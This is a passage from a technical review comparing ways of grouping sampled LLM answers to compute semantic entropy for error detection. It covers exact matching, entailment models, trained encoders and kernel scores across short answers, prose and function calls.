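| Number | Remove units and thousands separators; compare values with a tiny tolerance | "1,200" and "$1200" | "5 miles" and "5 km" |
| Option letter | Ignore case and spaces | "b" and "B" | The same letter after the options have changed order |
| Short text | Ignore case, punctuation and articles | "The Beatles" and "beatles" | "C" and "C++" |
| JSON | Sort the fields by name; write values in a standard form | The same fields in a different order | The codes "007" and "7", if both become numbers |
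| Date | Compare year, month and day; a missing month or day matches anything | "1 January 2000" and "2000-01-01" | Two different dates in 2000, by way of "2000" |

In the bones question, a rule that extracts numbers in any form reduces the six strings to 206 and 208, and the entropy falls from 1.61 to the correct 0.50. If the rule recognizes digits but not words, "Two hundred and six" stays in its own cluster and the entropy is 0.80. Clean-up can't remove every wrong split. For example, "UK" and "United Kingdom" remain different strings unless someone supplies a list of synonyms.

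Each clean-up rule discards information, and a wrong merge occurs when that information mattered. Removing units is safe if the question specifies the unit, and removing punctuation is safe for most names but not for the names of programming languages. Exact matching on the raw text makes almost no wrong merges, so adding a rule risks more of them in return for fewer wrong splits. The risk is much lower when the type of answer is known in advance, because the program can then apply only the rule for that type.

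Another advantage of converting each output to a single standard form is that matching remains an equivalence relation, because two outputs match exactly when their standard forms are identical. The order of the samples therefore makes no difference. Matching with tolerances or wildcards is not an equivalence relation. For example, two numbers can each be within the tolerance of a third but not of each other, though Chejarla found no such case with a relative tolerance of one in a million.

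The problem is more serious with the date rule, because "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other. Suppose a model gives the January date five times, the February date four times and "2000" once. If "2000" comes first, it becomes the cluster's representative and all ten samples join it. The entropy is then 0, so the model appears completely certain even though it is almost evenly divided between two dates. If the January date comes first, the clusters have six and four samples and the entropy is 0.67.

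Chejarla also notes that the wildcard loses precision even when there are only two answers, because "1 January 2000" and "2000" count as agreement although the source might support only the year. The date and JSON rules passed software tests, but none of the question sets in the study needed them, so the study does not show how often these problems occur in practice.

Using an entailment model doesn't reliably fix the errors that exact matching makes on numbers and dates. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, report that standard entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty". The models also handle different date formats poorly and often match nearby dates, such as 19 and 20 December 1988. The researchers therefore convert numbers to digits and dates to YYYY-MM-DD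 before clustering.

When grading dates, Lamb and colleagues compare only the parts that the reference answer specifies. If the reference is a year, any date in that year counts as correct. This avoids the wildcard problem because one reference sets the level of detail for every answer. Clustering has no reference answer, but when the question is known to ask for a year, a program can avoid the same problem by reducing every date to its year before comparing.

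### What happened in a direct test on short answers?

Chejarla ran the same experiment with both methods on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two sets of factual questions with short answers. The study used 1,000 questions from each set and eight open-weight models, from Ministral 3 8B to GLM 5. Each model answered each question once at temperature 0 (the setting with no deliberate randomness) to give an anchor answer, and ten times at temperature 0.8. The main analysis used exact matching after lowercasing the answers and removing punctuation and articles. A second analysis also counted two answers as equivalent if an entailment model, given the question, judged that each entailed the other.

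The study scored several methods both ways. Some computed discrete semantic entropy, either from one model's samples or from samples pooled from two models. Another, which Chejarla calls the contract, took two further answers, one from the same model with a different prompt and one from a different model, and counted how many agreed with the anchor.

| Method | AUROC, normalised exact matching | AUROC, with entailment |
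|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 3 samples | 0.815 | 0.800 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 0.824 | 0.808 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.822 | 0.807 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples from two models | 0.828 | 0.802 |
| Contract, anchor and two further answers | 0.837 | 0.820 |

Entailment-based clustering lowered the AUROC of every method that relied on agreement by 0.011 to 0.026. These results are not independent, because all the methods used the same pool of answers and the same entailment model, but they do show that the drop is not specific to one scoring rule.

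In this study, semantic entropy returns the most common answer among the samples, so changing the clusters can change which answer is graded. Because the contract always returns the anchor, its drop from 0.837 to 0.820 comes entirely from the change in the score.

The second analysis accepted every pair that normalised exact matching accepted, and then added more. The entailment model therefore could not have wrongly split identical answers, so the worse results must come from the pairs it added.

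Chejarla checked a random sample of 200 of the 9,812 added pairs. Of these, 175 were acceptable (such as "yale" and "yale university"), 9 were debatable, and 16 (8%) were clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 were pairs of different short names from TriviaQA, including "kiwano" with "kiwi" and "bagpuss" with "casper". If the sample is representative, the model made nearly 800 clearly wrong merges.

Most of the added merges were right, yet the ranking got worse. The wrong merges may have done disproportionate damage. Merging two names that compete as answers to one question removes the disagreement that the score is meant to detect, while merging "yale" with "yale university" may shift the score only slightly. The largest drop was for samples pooled from two models, which is consistent with this explanation because those samples probably contain more competing names. Alternatively, differences in wording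 may have carried some information about correctness, which the correct merges removed. Chejarla did not measure the effect of the wrong merges on each method, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The result applies to one small entailment model, DeBERTa-v3-small. Chejarla chose it because the larger DeBERTa that Kuhn and colleagues used was too slow for the 297,463 pairs of answers, and expects that a larger model would avoid most of the wrong merges. One person labelled the audited pairs. The prompts also asked for a separate answer line, which limits variation in wording and so favours exact matching. Chejarla therefore treats the experiment as a check on the study's other conclusions, not as a general finding about entailment.

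*SePer* (2025), which measures how useful retrieved documents are to a model, reports that on short answers, entailment agrees with human judgements of equivalence much better than traditional word matching does, and almost as well as GPT-4. This is compatible with Chejarla's result, because a test can judge more pairs correctly overall and still rank errors less well if its mistakes fall on pairs of competing answers.

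Entailment models also wrongly separate short answers that mean the same thing. McCabe and colleagues compared each method's grouping with a person's. On questions where the person judged that all the answers had the same meaning, a DeBERTa model wrongly separated 11% of pairs on average and a prompted language model 20%. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* describes an extreme case, in which adding the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" to the text made an entailment model reject even nearly identical answers. Checking for identical strings first, as Chejarla did, removes the most obvious of these errors.

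*Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) provides some evidence for clustering. Its method combines clusters of sampled answers with a model's assessment of its own answers. Removing the clustering step lowered the method's score in all seven settings tested on each question set, by 0.016 to 0.066 on TriviaQA and by 0.055 to 0.111 on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. But the comparison was with no clustering at all, and normalised exact matching might have recovered part of the difference.

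Hoche and colleagues obtained the largest gains by replacing a standard entailment model with one trained to recognise when two answers state the same fact. This raised the average AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.583 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and from 0.490 to 0.716 on WebQuestions, another set of short factual questions. The starting figures are far below the 0.807 that Chejarla obtained with entailment and ten samples, although the models, question sets and sampling settings differ. One likely reason for the gap is that the models Hoche and colleagues tested gave a mix of short answers and full sentences, which entailment models tend to separate even when the fact is the same. Exact matching would separate them too, so neither standard test suits answers that vary so much in form. Hoche and colleagues did not test normalised exact matching, and Chejarla did not test a judge trained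 for the task, so the two studies do not show how much such a judge would add once the answers are short and clean.

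## How do the two methods compare on free-form prose?

A full sentence can be worded in many more ways than a name or a number. Suppose a model always gives the same answer, but its sentence involves ten independent choices of wording, such as "was written by" or "is the work of", each between two equally likely options. The sentence then has 1,024 possible wordings. Ten samples will all differ about 96% of the time, in which case exact matching puts each one in its own cluster and the discrete semantic entropy is log 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. More samples barely help, since twenty will all differ 83% of the time, raising the score to log 20, or 3.00. Even with only five such choices, ten samples contain about nine different strings on average.

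Cleaning up the text first rarely solves this. Farquhar and colleagues give three sampled answers naming Portugal as the home of fado that differ only in the quotation marks around "fado", which a rule can remove. But when the question is which construction sector covers refineries and mills, one of their sampled answers begins "All the above" and another repeats the question's whole list of plants, and no fixed rule turns one into the other.

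### What did the first studies measure?

The early studies of entailment clustering did not compare it with exact-match clusters. They compared it with predictive entropy, which also treats every wording as a separate outcome but takes each wording's probability from the model:

PE = − (1/M) Σ log p(s), summed over the M samples s

Predictive entropy can exceed log M, the maximum score under exact matching. If every sampled sentence has a probability of one in a thousand, the predictive entropy is 6.9, and if the probability is one in a million, it is 13.8. Exact matching gives 2.30 in both cases if the ten samples all differ. Predictive entropy can therefore still rank questions when exact matching can't, which makes it a stronger baseline on prose.

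Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.802 for predictive entropy averaged over each answer's tokens. On CoQA the figures were 0.767 and 0.753. Most of these answers were short, so clustering had little variation in wording to remove. Farquhar and colleagues later found bugs in the 2023 code that had made its results much worse.

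Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment model against 300 hand-labelled samples from each question set. Its judgements of equivalence were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.3% on CoQA. But its accuracy was only 61% on 100 judgements of answers sampled at temperature 1.5, which makes outputs much more random. Many of those answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and predictive entropy did better than semantic entropy on them.

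In the 2024 experiments, Farquhar and colleagues asked six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families to answer each question in a single brief but complete sentence. The questions covered trivia, Wikipedia articles, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic, and the answers averaged 96 characters. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and predictive entropy 0.691. This gap of 0.10 is much larger than the 2023 gaps of 0.01 to 0.03, which fits the idea that longer answers vary more in wording. However, the models, the entailment judge and the entropy formula also changed from 2023, so length may explain only part of the difference.

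Paragraphs raise another problem, because two paragraphs can agree on some claims and disagree on others. One biography might describe a person's family and another the same person's career, and even a perfect judge would say that neither entails the other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times in as few words as possible. They then computed the entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions.

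This method had a higher AUROC than two methods that asked GPT-4 whether the claim was true. Its errors came mainly from questions that missed the point of the claim. The procedure turns most of the prose into short answers, but exact matching is still inadequate because the original claim is a sentence and would almost never match a two-word answer.

### How closely do the clusters match a person's?

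In 2025, McCabe and colleagues compared several clustering methods with human judgement. They used GPT-4-turbo to help write 131 questions that each had several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered every question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning.

The comparison used three scores:

- Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs on which the method and the person agree that the two answers are the same or different.
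- The Fowlkes–Mallows index (FMI) considers only pairs that someone put together. It is the number of pairs that both the method and the person put together, divided by the geometric mean of the number each put together.
- Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

A small example shows how the scores differ. Suppose a person sorts six answers into groups of three, two and one.

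| Method's grouping | Pairwise agreement | FMI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the groups of two and one | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Splits one answer from the group of three | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Puts every answer in its own cluster | 0.73 | 0 | 0.72 |

Pairwise agreement doesn't distinguish the merge from the split. Because most pairs really are different, the score is also 0.73 in the last row, where the method found no matches. A high agreement score is therefore less impressive when a question has many distinct answers.

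The next table gives results for questions where the person found more than one meaning. The last two methods convert each answer to a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and group answers whose vectors lie within a chosen radius.

| Method | Pairwise agreement | FMI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini with the question | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa without the question | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
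| Vectors, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Vectors, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The first three methods have similar scores, and none is best on every measure. With the wider radius, which merges more answers, the FMI falls only to 0.79 but the NMI falls to 0.27. DeBERTa's lower NMI may therefore mean that more of its mistakes were wrong merges.

These scores probably overstate how well the methods work on free-form prose, since each question needed only a few words in reply. They also depend on one person's judgement about how finely to divide the answers.

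### Where do the standard tests fail?

Hoche and colleagues tested for specific weaknesses using pairs of answers for which the right decision was known. They built the pairs from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to NQ-Open questions. They tested an entailment model, the language model's own internal state after the last token of each answer, and a general sentence encoder, which converts texts to vectors that are compared by the angle between them. The last column gives the result for an encoder they trained themselves.

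| Pair of answers | Same fact? | Standard test | Average similarity | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare name | Yes | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full sentence and bare name | Yes | Sentence encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
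| Correct and incorrect answers with the same last four words | No | Internal state | 0.87 | 0.35 |

Each type has 1,000 pairs except the last, which has 491 because few natural answers fit the description.

The sentence encoder's result is the most damaging. It gives an average similarity score of 0.91 to pairs of sentences that differ only in the key fact, such as whether Charles Darwin or Alfred Wallace wrote a certain book, but only 0.36 to a correct sentence paired with the same answer as a bare name. Because these contradictory pairs score higher on average than the matching ones, no threshold can group all the matching answers and keep all the contradictory ones apart.

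For the entailment model, the similarity is the probability of entailment averaged over the two directions. Hoche and colleagues explain the 0.29 by the extra detail in the longer answer, which prevents the shorter one from entailing it. But this doesn't explain the low probability in the other direction, from the longer answer to the shorter one it contains. An average of 0.29 means that probability was at most 0.58, so the model often missed that entailment too.

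These pairs are extreme cases because each combines the shortest of 20 samples with the longest. Some are also not strictly equivalent. In one pair, the shorter sample is "Charles Darwin" and the longer is a sentence adding that the book was published in 1859. Both give the same answer to the question, but the longer one makes a second claim that could be false.

The entailment model was tested only on pairs that should match, so its low scores do not show whether it can tell matching answers from contradictory ones. A fair comparison would run every test on every type of pair.

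### What if one answer is more precise than the other?

Reasonable judges can disagree about whether two answers are equivalent. Farquhar and colleagues print three sampled answers about when a television service launched, one giving "1998" and two giving "1 October 1998". Strict entailment separates the year from the full date, which gives an entropy of 0.64. Exact matching produces the same groups because the two full-date sentences are identical. Predictive entropy correctly treated the answer as reliable.

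The year and the full date are the same answer if the user wants only the year, but not if the user wants the day. The word "when" doesn't specify which. The reference answer in the data was just the year, and a grader that accepts the full date as correct applies a looser standard than the clustering test. Putting the two in separate clusters then raises the entropy of a correct answer, which lowers the AUROC.

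Entailment-based clustering is itself inconsistent in how it treats precision. In the refinery example, it grouped "industrial sector" with the more specific "heavy industrial sector". It also wrongly grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", even though that difference mattered.

Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid choosing between merging answers and splitting them. Their example is the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial* for. The sampled answers are George VI, Queen Elizabeth II, "queen elizabeth" and Edward VIII. "Queen Elizabeth II" entails "queen elizabeth", but not the reverse, because the vaguer name could also refer to Elizabeth I or to George VI's wife, who was crowned with him in 1937.

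Their method records the one-way entailment and treats the vaguer answer as a set of possibilities. It divides that answer's probability equally between Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. The table shows the result for the probabilities in their example, rescaled to sum to one.

| Treatment of "queen elizabeth" | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from Elizabeth II | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.07 |
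| Merged with Elizabeth II | 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.90 |
| Divided between Elizabeth II and another Elizabeth | 0.625, 0.1875, 0.0625, 0.125 | 1.04 |

The equal division is a convention, and it is probably too cautious here, because "queen elizabeth" is unlikely to refer to Elizabeth I in an answer to a question about a twentieth-century composer.

The full method also reserves probability for possible answers that did not appear in the samples. This makes it unsuitable for prose, where any particular long sentence has a tiny probability, so nearly all the probability would go to unseen answers, as Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge. On short answers, the method outperformed semantic entropy in most of their 40 experiments, but they did not test how much of the gain came from its handling of precision.

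### Can a score use degrees of similarity instead?

Kernel language entropy skips the clustering step and takes partial agreement between answers into account. The version that McCabe and colleagues used converts each entailment label to a number (1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction), then adds the numbers for the two directions to give each pair of answers a weight between 0 and 2.

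The program puts these weights in a matrix W and computes L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix of each answer's total weight. It then calculates the matrix exponential e^(−0.3L), which spreads similarity through the network so that closely linked answers are treated like a single answer. Finally, it scales the result so that its eigenvalues add up to one, and uses them instead of the cluster probabilities in the entropy formula.

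Suppose ten samples consist of five copies of one answer and five of another. The result depends on how the two answers are related.

| Relation between the two answers | Weight | Semantic entropy, strict rule | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| A year and a full date in that year | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Neutral in both directions | 1 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Contradictory | 0 | 0.69 | 1.37 |

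The strict rule gives the year and the full date the same entropy as two contradictory dates. Kernel language entropy scores the year and the full date much closer to full agreement. Its weakness, shown in the third row, is that two different answers count as half similar whenever the judge labels them neutral rather than contradictory.

Another graded score, which McCabe and colleagues call U_EigV, uses entailment probabilities to estimate the number of meanings, which need not be a whole number. A third, semantic nearest neighbour entropy (SNNE), can use any measure of similarity. In their tests it used ROUGE-L, a form of string matching that gives credit for partial matches by measuring the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

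McCabe and colleagues compared eleven scores on one-sentence answers that five models gave to three sets of questions. They calculated each score's AUROC in every setting, simulated comparisons between the scores to account for sampling error, and estimated each score's overall rank.

| Score | Uses meaning? | Likely rank out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | Yes, graded | 1–3 |
| U_EigV | Yes, graded | 1–3 |
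| Predictive entropy | No | 3–4 |
| SNNE with word overlap | No, graded | 6 |
| Semantic entropy, either version | Yes, clusters | 7–11 |

In McCabe and colleagues' study, two scores that ignore meaning ranked above semantic entropy, reversing Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 result. The entailment model may be part of the reason. McCabe and colleagues used a DeBERTa model without giving it the question, whereas Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 with the question for sentence-length answers. McCabe and colleagues also tested newer language models. Their result does not support exact matching, because predictive entropy can still use the models' probabilities when every string is different.

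### Can a model learn to recognise the same answer?

Graded scores reduce the effect of the judge's mistakes, but Hoche and colleagues tried to remove the mistakes themselves by training a new judge. They fine-tuned a general sentence encoder to place answers close together when they state the same fact in reply to the same question.

Labelling pairs of answers by hand would have been expensive, so the study used correctness to infer whether two answers were equivalent. Two correct answers to a factual question usually state the same fact, while a correct answer and an incorrect one state different facts. The study drew ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions, and a larger model compared every answer with the reference. This left 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect one.

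Each training example is a triplet from one question: a correct answer a, a second correct answer p and an incorrect answer n. The encoder reads the question together with each answer and produces a vector. Training minimises

loss = max(0, sim(a, n) − sim(a, p) + 0.2)

where sim is the similarity of two vectors. If the correct pair scores 0.6 and the mixed pair 0.5, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the correct pair is ahead by 0.2.

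The incorrect answer matters because it usually shares the correct answers' topic and much of their wording, so the encoder has to distinguish them by the fact itself. Hoche and colleagues checked this by changing the training data and measuring the average AUROC of a graded score.

| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.679 |
| Matching pairs only | 0.650 |
| Incorrect answers from other questions | 0.705 |
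| Incorrect answers from the same question | 0.759 |

Leaving out the question lowered the last figure to 0.742. Including the question therefore helps, but most of the improvement comes from the choice of training examples.

The encoder's training data contains no pairs of matching wrong answers, so it might have learned to recognise correct answers rather than equivalent ones. In one check, it gave a similarity of 0.980 to two sentences that both name Madrid as the capital of France, and 0.975 to the corresponding pair about Paris. This is reassuring, but it is a single example. A larger test would matter because a judge that put repeated wrong answers in separate clusters would raise their entropy and improve the AUROC for a reason unrelated to equivalence.

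### Is the test of sameness what limits performance?

Hoche and colleagues evaluated the encoder with six models, three that answer text questions and three that answer questions about images. They ran each model on three question sets, for 18 settings in total. The table gives the average AUROCs and separates the effect of the test from the effect of the scoring rule. "Heat" and "Matérn" are two ways of spreading similarity through the network.

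| Scoring rule | Entailment model | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, discrete | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy, probability-weighted | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel language entropy, Matérn | 0.682 | 0.756 |

Replacing the test adds between 0.07 and 0.12, while replacing the scoring rule adds up to 0.07 with the entailment model but only about 0.03 with the encoder. The test therefore matters more, as Hoche and colleagues claim, but the scoring rule also matters when the test is poor.

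Part of the remaining difference between clusters and graded scores comes from the threshold. Clustering with the encoder requires choosing how similar two answers must be, and the table uses 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lifts the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.724 to 0.751, nearly level with the graded scores. Lowering it to 0.3 cuts the AUROC to 0.656, which suggests that merging too much did more damage here than splitting too much. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 to avoid tuning the method on the test questions.

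Hoche and colleagues acknowledge earlier reports that switching between existing tests brings little improvement, and argue that this is because none of those tests suits the task. The human comparison by McCabe and colleagues is consistent with that explanation, since three quite different tests agreed with the person about equally often. If all the available tests make a similar number of mistakes, we can learn little about what a better test could achieve by swapping them.

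But how much the method gains also depends on how the model writes its answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, which keeps the answers similar in form. Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on length or form, so their samples could vary in the way that entailment models handle worst. The encoder raised the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy by an average of 0.18 on the text questions, compared with 0.05 on the image questions.

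In some settings, discrete semantic entropy with entailment-based clusters did worse than chance. With answers from Phi-3.5-mini, its AUROC was 0.46 on TriviaQA and 0.44 on WebQuestions, so it tended to rate wrong answers as more certain than correct ones. If the entailment model had wrongly split equivalent answers equally often on all questions, the AUROC would only have moved towards 0.5. The wrong splits must have been more common among correct answers, perhaps because Phi-3.5-mini varied the length of its answers more when it knew the subject. Across the 18 settings, a score that averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens of a single answer, without comparing samples, had a higher AUROC than discrete semantic entropy (0.640 against 0.612).

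Hoche and colleagues compared their encoder with a DeBERTa entailment model, sentence encoders and internal states. The most important missing comparison is with a general-purpose language model prompted to act as the judge, which Farquhar and colleagues used for sentence-length answers. Such a model can be given the question and instructed to ignore differences in length. Hoche and colleagues' results are strong evidence against using standard entailment models for answers of mixed length, but they don't show whether a specially trained encoder is more accurate than a capable language model asked whether two answers state the same fact. The encoder does need only one pass per answer and would take much less compute to run.

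## What happened when both methods were tried on function calls?

A model has much less freedom in writing a function call than a sentence, because the function's definition fixes the names, a grammar fixes the punctuation, and often only a few values are left to choose. Exact matching should therefore suit function calls better than prose. Ye and colleagues found that it worked much better than entailment clustering on function calls. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.75 when exact matching formed the clusters and 0.60 when an entailment model did.

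Ye and colleagues stress that this comparison covers only one model and one set of tasks. They report it as a negative result that led them to drop entailment clustering, not as a full evaluation. The rest of their study covers eight models and compares exact matching with a test designed for function calls and with scores that need no clusters.

### How did the experiment work?

Ye and colleagues used five sets of requests from a public benchmark, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Each request includes the definitions of the functions the model may call.

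| Task | What the model has to do | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Call the one function provided | 400 |
| Multiple | Choose the right function from several and call it | 200 |
| Parallel | Call the one function provided several times | 200 |
| Parallel-multiple | Make several calls, choosing from several functions | 200 |
| Irrelevance | Make no call, because the function provided can't help | 240 |

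In one parallel request, the user asks for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5, so the model has to call the same music function twice. In one irrelevance request, the user wants the area of a triangle, but the only function available calculates body mass index.

The eight open-weight models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families and had between 0.5 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request once at temperature 0 for grading, and ten more times at temperature 1 to compute semantic entropy. The grader parsed each call and counted it as correct if it agreed with a reference, without running it.

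The main analysis left out answers that Python could not parse, which averaged 3.4% of the total, because a call that can't run can't do any harm. Counting them as errors barely changed the ranking of the scores. The "combined tasks" below are the 1,000 requests that the model can answer with the functions provided, which are all the requests except the irrelevance ones.

### How far can the entailment result be trusted?

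The standard error for one model on the combined tasks is typically about 0.03, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.15. The gap was the same for the discrete and probability-weighted versions of semantic entropy. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to entailment being the wrong relation for structured outputs, but they do not report whether the entailment model mostly merged different calls or split equivalent ones.

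A later study suggests that the trouble comes from small entailment models, not from judging calls by meaning. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently agents behave, meaning systems in which a model takes a series of actions towards a goal. The researchers had GPT-4.1 label pairs of actions as entailment, neutral or contradiction. To check the labels, they used a program to sort pairs of function calls into three groups.

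| Pair of calls | Pairs | Labelled entailment | Labelled contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same function, same arguments | 1,602 | 97.6% | 2.3% |
| Same function, different arguments | 343 | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Different functions | 695 | 0% | 100% |

On another sample of agent actions, four other general-purpose language models assigned the same label as GPT-4.1 95% to 98% of the time. DeBERTa-v3-large, an entailment model, did so 41.6% of the time.

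The check mostly shows that GPT-4.1 can do what a simple program already does. A rule that compares names and arguments would have matched every pair in the first row, whereas GPT-4.1 labeled about 37 of those pairs contradictory. A judge would be useful for calls that look different but have the same effect. Some of the 6.1% may be of that kind, but Abichandani and colleagues checked only 30 pairs by hand, agreeing with GPT-4.1 on 29. They also didn't measure how well GPT-4.1's clusters predict errors, so their study has no AUROC to compare with the 0.75 for exact matching.

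### Comparing calls by their syntax trees

Ye and colleagues adapted syntax-tree matching to function calls. A parser turns each call into a syntax tree, a record of its parts and how they fit together. The program then reads the function's name from the tree and stores the arguments as a dictionary, an unordered set of name–value pairs. Two calls match if their function names and dictionaries are equal. Parsing discards spaces and the choice of quotation marks, and the order of the arguments does not matter.

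One request in the benchmark is for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 units and a height of 5 units. The function takes a base, a height and an optional unit, which defaults to "units". Suppose a model's ten samples contain three versions of the call.

| Call | Samples | Exact matching | Syntax-tree matching | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5)` | 5 | A | A | A |
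| `calculate_triangle_area(height=5, base=10)` | 3 | B | A | A |
| `calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5, unit="units")` | 2 | C | B | A |
| **Discrete semantic entropy** | | **1.03** | **0.50** | **0** |

Exact matching forms three clusters. Syntax-tree matching merges the two calls that differ only in argument order, but keeps the call with `unit="units"` separate because its dictionary has an extra entry. All three calls do the same thing, so the correct entropy is 0.

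A program could remove the remaining wrong split by filling in default values before it compares the calls. This is easy for some functions in the benchmark, such as `circle_properties.get`, whose definition has a separate field recording that `get_area` defaults to true. But the default for the triangle function appears only in an English description of the argument, so a program would first have to interpret that description.

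Syntax-tree matching also compares values literally, so "New York" and "NYC" count as different cities. This matters most when an argument is free text. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, studied question-answering systems that call tools, and left the tool call out of their semantic entropy calculation because their tools were simple to call. They noted that when the call is a question to a specialised language model, the same call can be worded in many ways, and a method would need to group the equivalent wordings. Syntax-tree matching would hardly help there, because it would compare the whole question literally, as a single value.

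### How much do syntax trees improve the score?

The gain over exact matching is small. The table gives the AUROC of probability-weighted semantic entropy, averaged over the eight models. Ye and colleagues also calculated the difference for each model. The last two columns give the median difference and the p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method consistently scores higher.

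| Task | Exact matching | Syntax trees | Median difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.73 | 0.75 | +0.022 | 0.31 |
| Multiple | 0.73 | 0.75 | +0.029 | 0.25 |
| Parallel | 0.66 | 0.69 | +0.014 | 0.02 |
| Parallel-multiple | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.020 | 0.46 |
| Combined tasks | 0.72 | 0.74 | +0.020 | 0.06 |
| Simple with irrelevance | 0.76 | 0.75 | −0.004 | 0.38 |
| Combined with irrelevance | 0.74 | 0.74 | +0.005 | 0.31 |

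The test has little power with only eight models, and nearly all of them must agree for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The study ran it on ten sets of requests, including three smaller combinations that the table omits. Only the parallel tasks gave a significant result, and one in ten is weak evidence. The median difference was positive on nine of the ten sets, but the sets overlap, so these are not nine independent confirmations. A small real gain from syntax trees is still the most plausible explanation, because they remove wrong splits that are known to occur and add hardly any wrong merges.

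Replacing entropy with the majority-vote share makes almost no difference. On the combined tasks, the majority-vote share had an AUROC of 0.72 with exact matching and 0.74 with syntax trees, the same as discrete semantic entropy.

The gain disappears when the test includes requests that no available function fits. A correct refusal contains no call to score, so Ye and colleagues kept only the requests of this kind where the model made a call anyway, between 37 and 215 of the 240 depending on the model. All these calls are wrong. Models might vary the form of their calls more when no function fits, and exact matching would keep that variation as a useful warning while syntax-tree matching would discard it. The study did not test this explanation.

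### Why does exact matching do so well here?

Function calls vary much less from sample to sample than ordinary answers. Ye and colleagues found that the average token probability was 0.97 on the combined function-calling tasks and 0.71 on the factual questions in Natural Questions. If every token in a 20-token output had these probabilities, a given string would have a probability of 0.54 for the function calls and 0.001 for the questions. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 clusters for the function calls and 6.4 for the questions.

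Most tokens in a call also have a probability close to 1, and fewer than five are noticeably uncertain. Because calls vary so little in form, exact matching rarely puts equivalent calls in separate groups, so a better test has few errors to correct.

But low variation also makes errors harder to detect from the samples. One request was for information about events in nineteenth-century France and the market value of two sculptures by Auguste Rodin. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct added `year=1882` to its last call, an argument the function doesn't have. All the samples contained this mistake and differed only in details such as the kind of quotation mark. Syntax-tree matching therefore puts them in one cluster with an entropy of 0, which indicates no uncertainty. Exact matching can give a higher score here, but only because of differences unrelated to the error.

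The samples did not show the uncertainty visible in the token probabilities, where `year` scored below 1. If a model gives a probability of 0.95 to a wrong argument and 0.05 to the right one, ten samples will all contain the wrong argument about 60% of the time, and no clustering test can then detect any uncertainty. If the wrong argument has a probability of 0.99, this happens about 90% of the time.

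### One output can do as well as ten

The sequence likelihood score, or G-NLL, reads the doubt directly from the token probabilities. It needs only the model's temperature-0 output, in which every token is the most likely next one:

G-NLL = − Σ log p(t), summed over the tokens t of that output

Here p(t) is the probability of a token given the request and the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.95 adds 0.05 to the score, and one with probability 0.99 adds 0.01, even if no sample would have differed.

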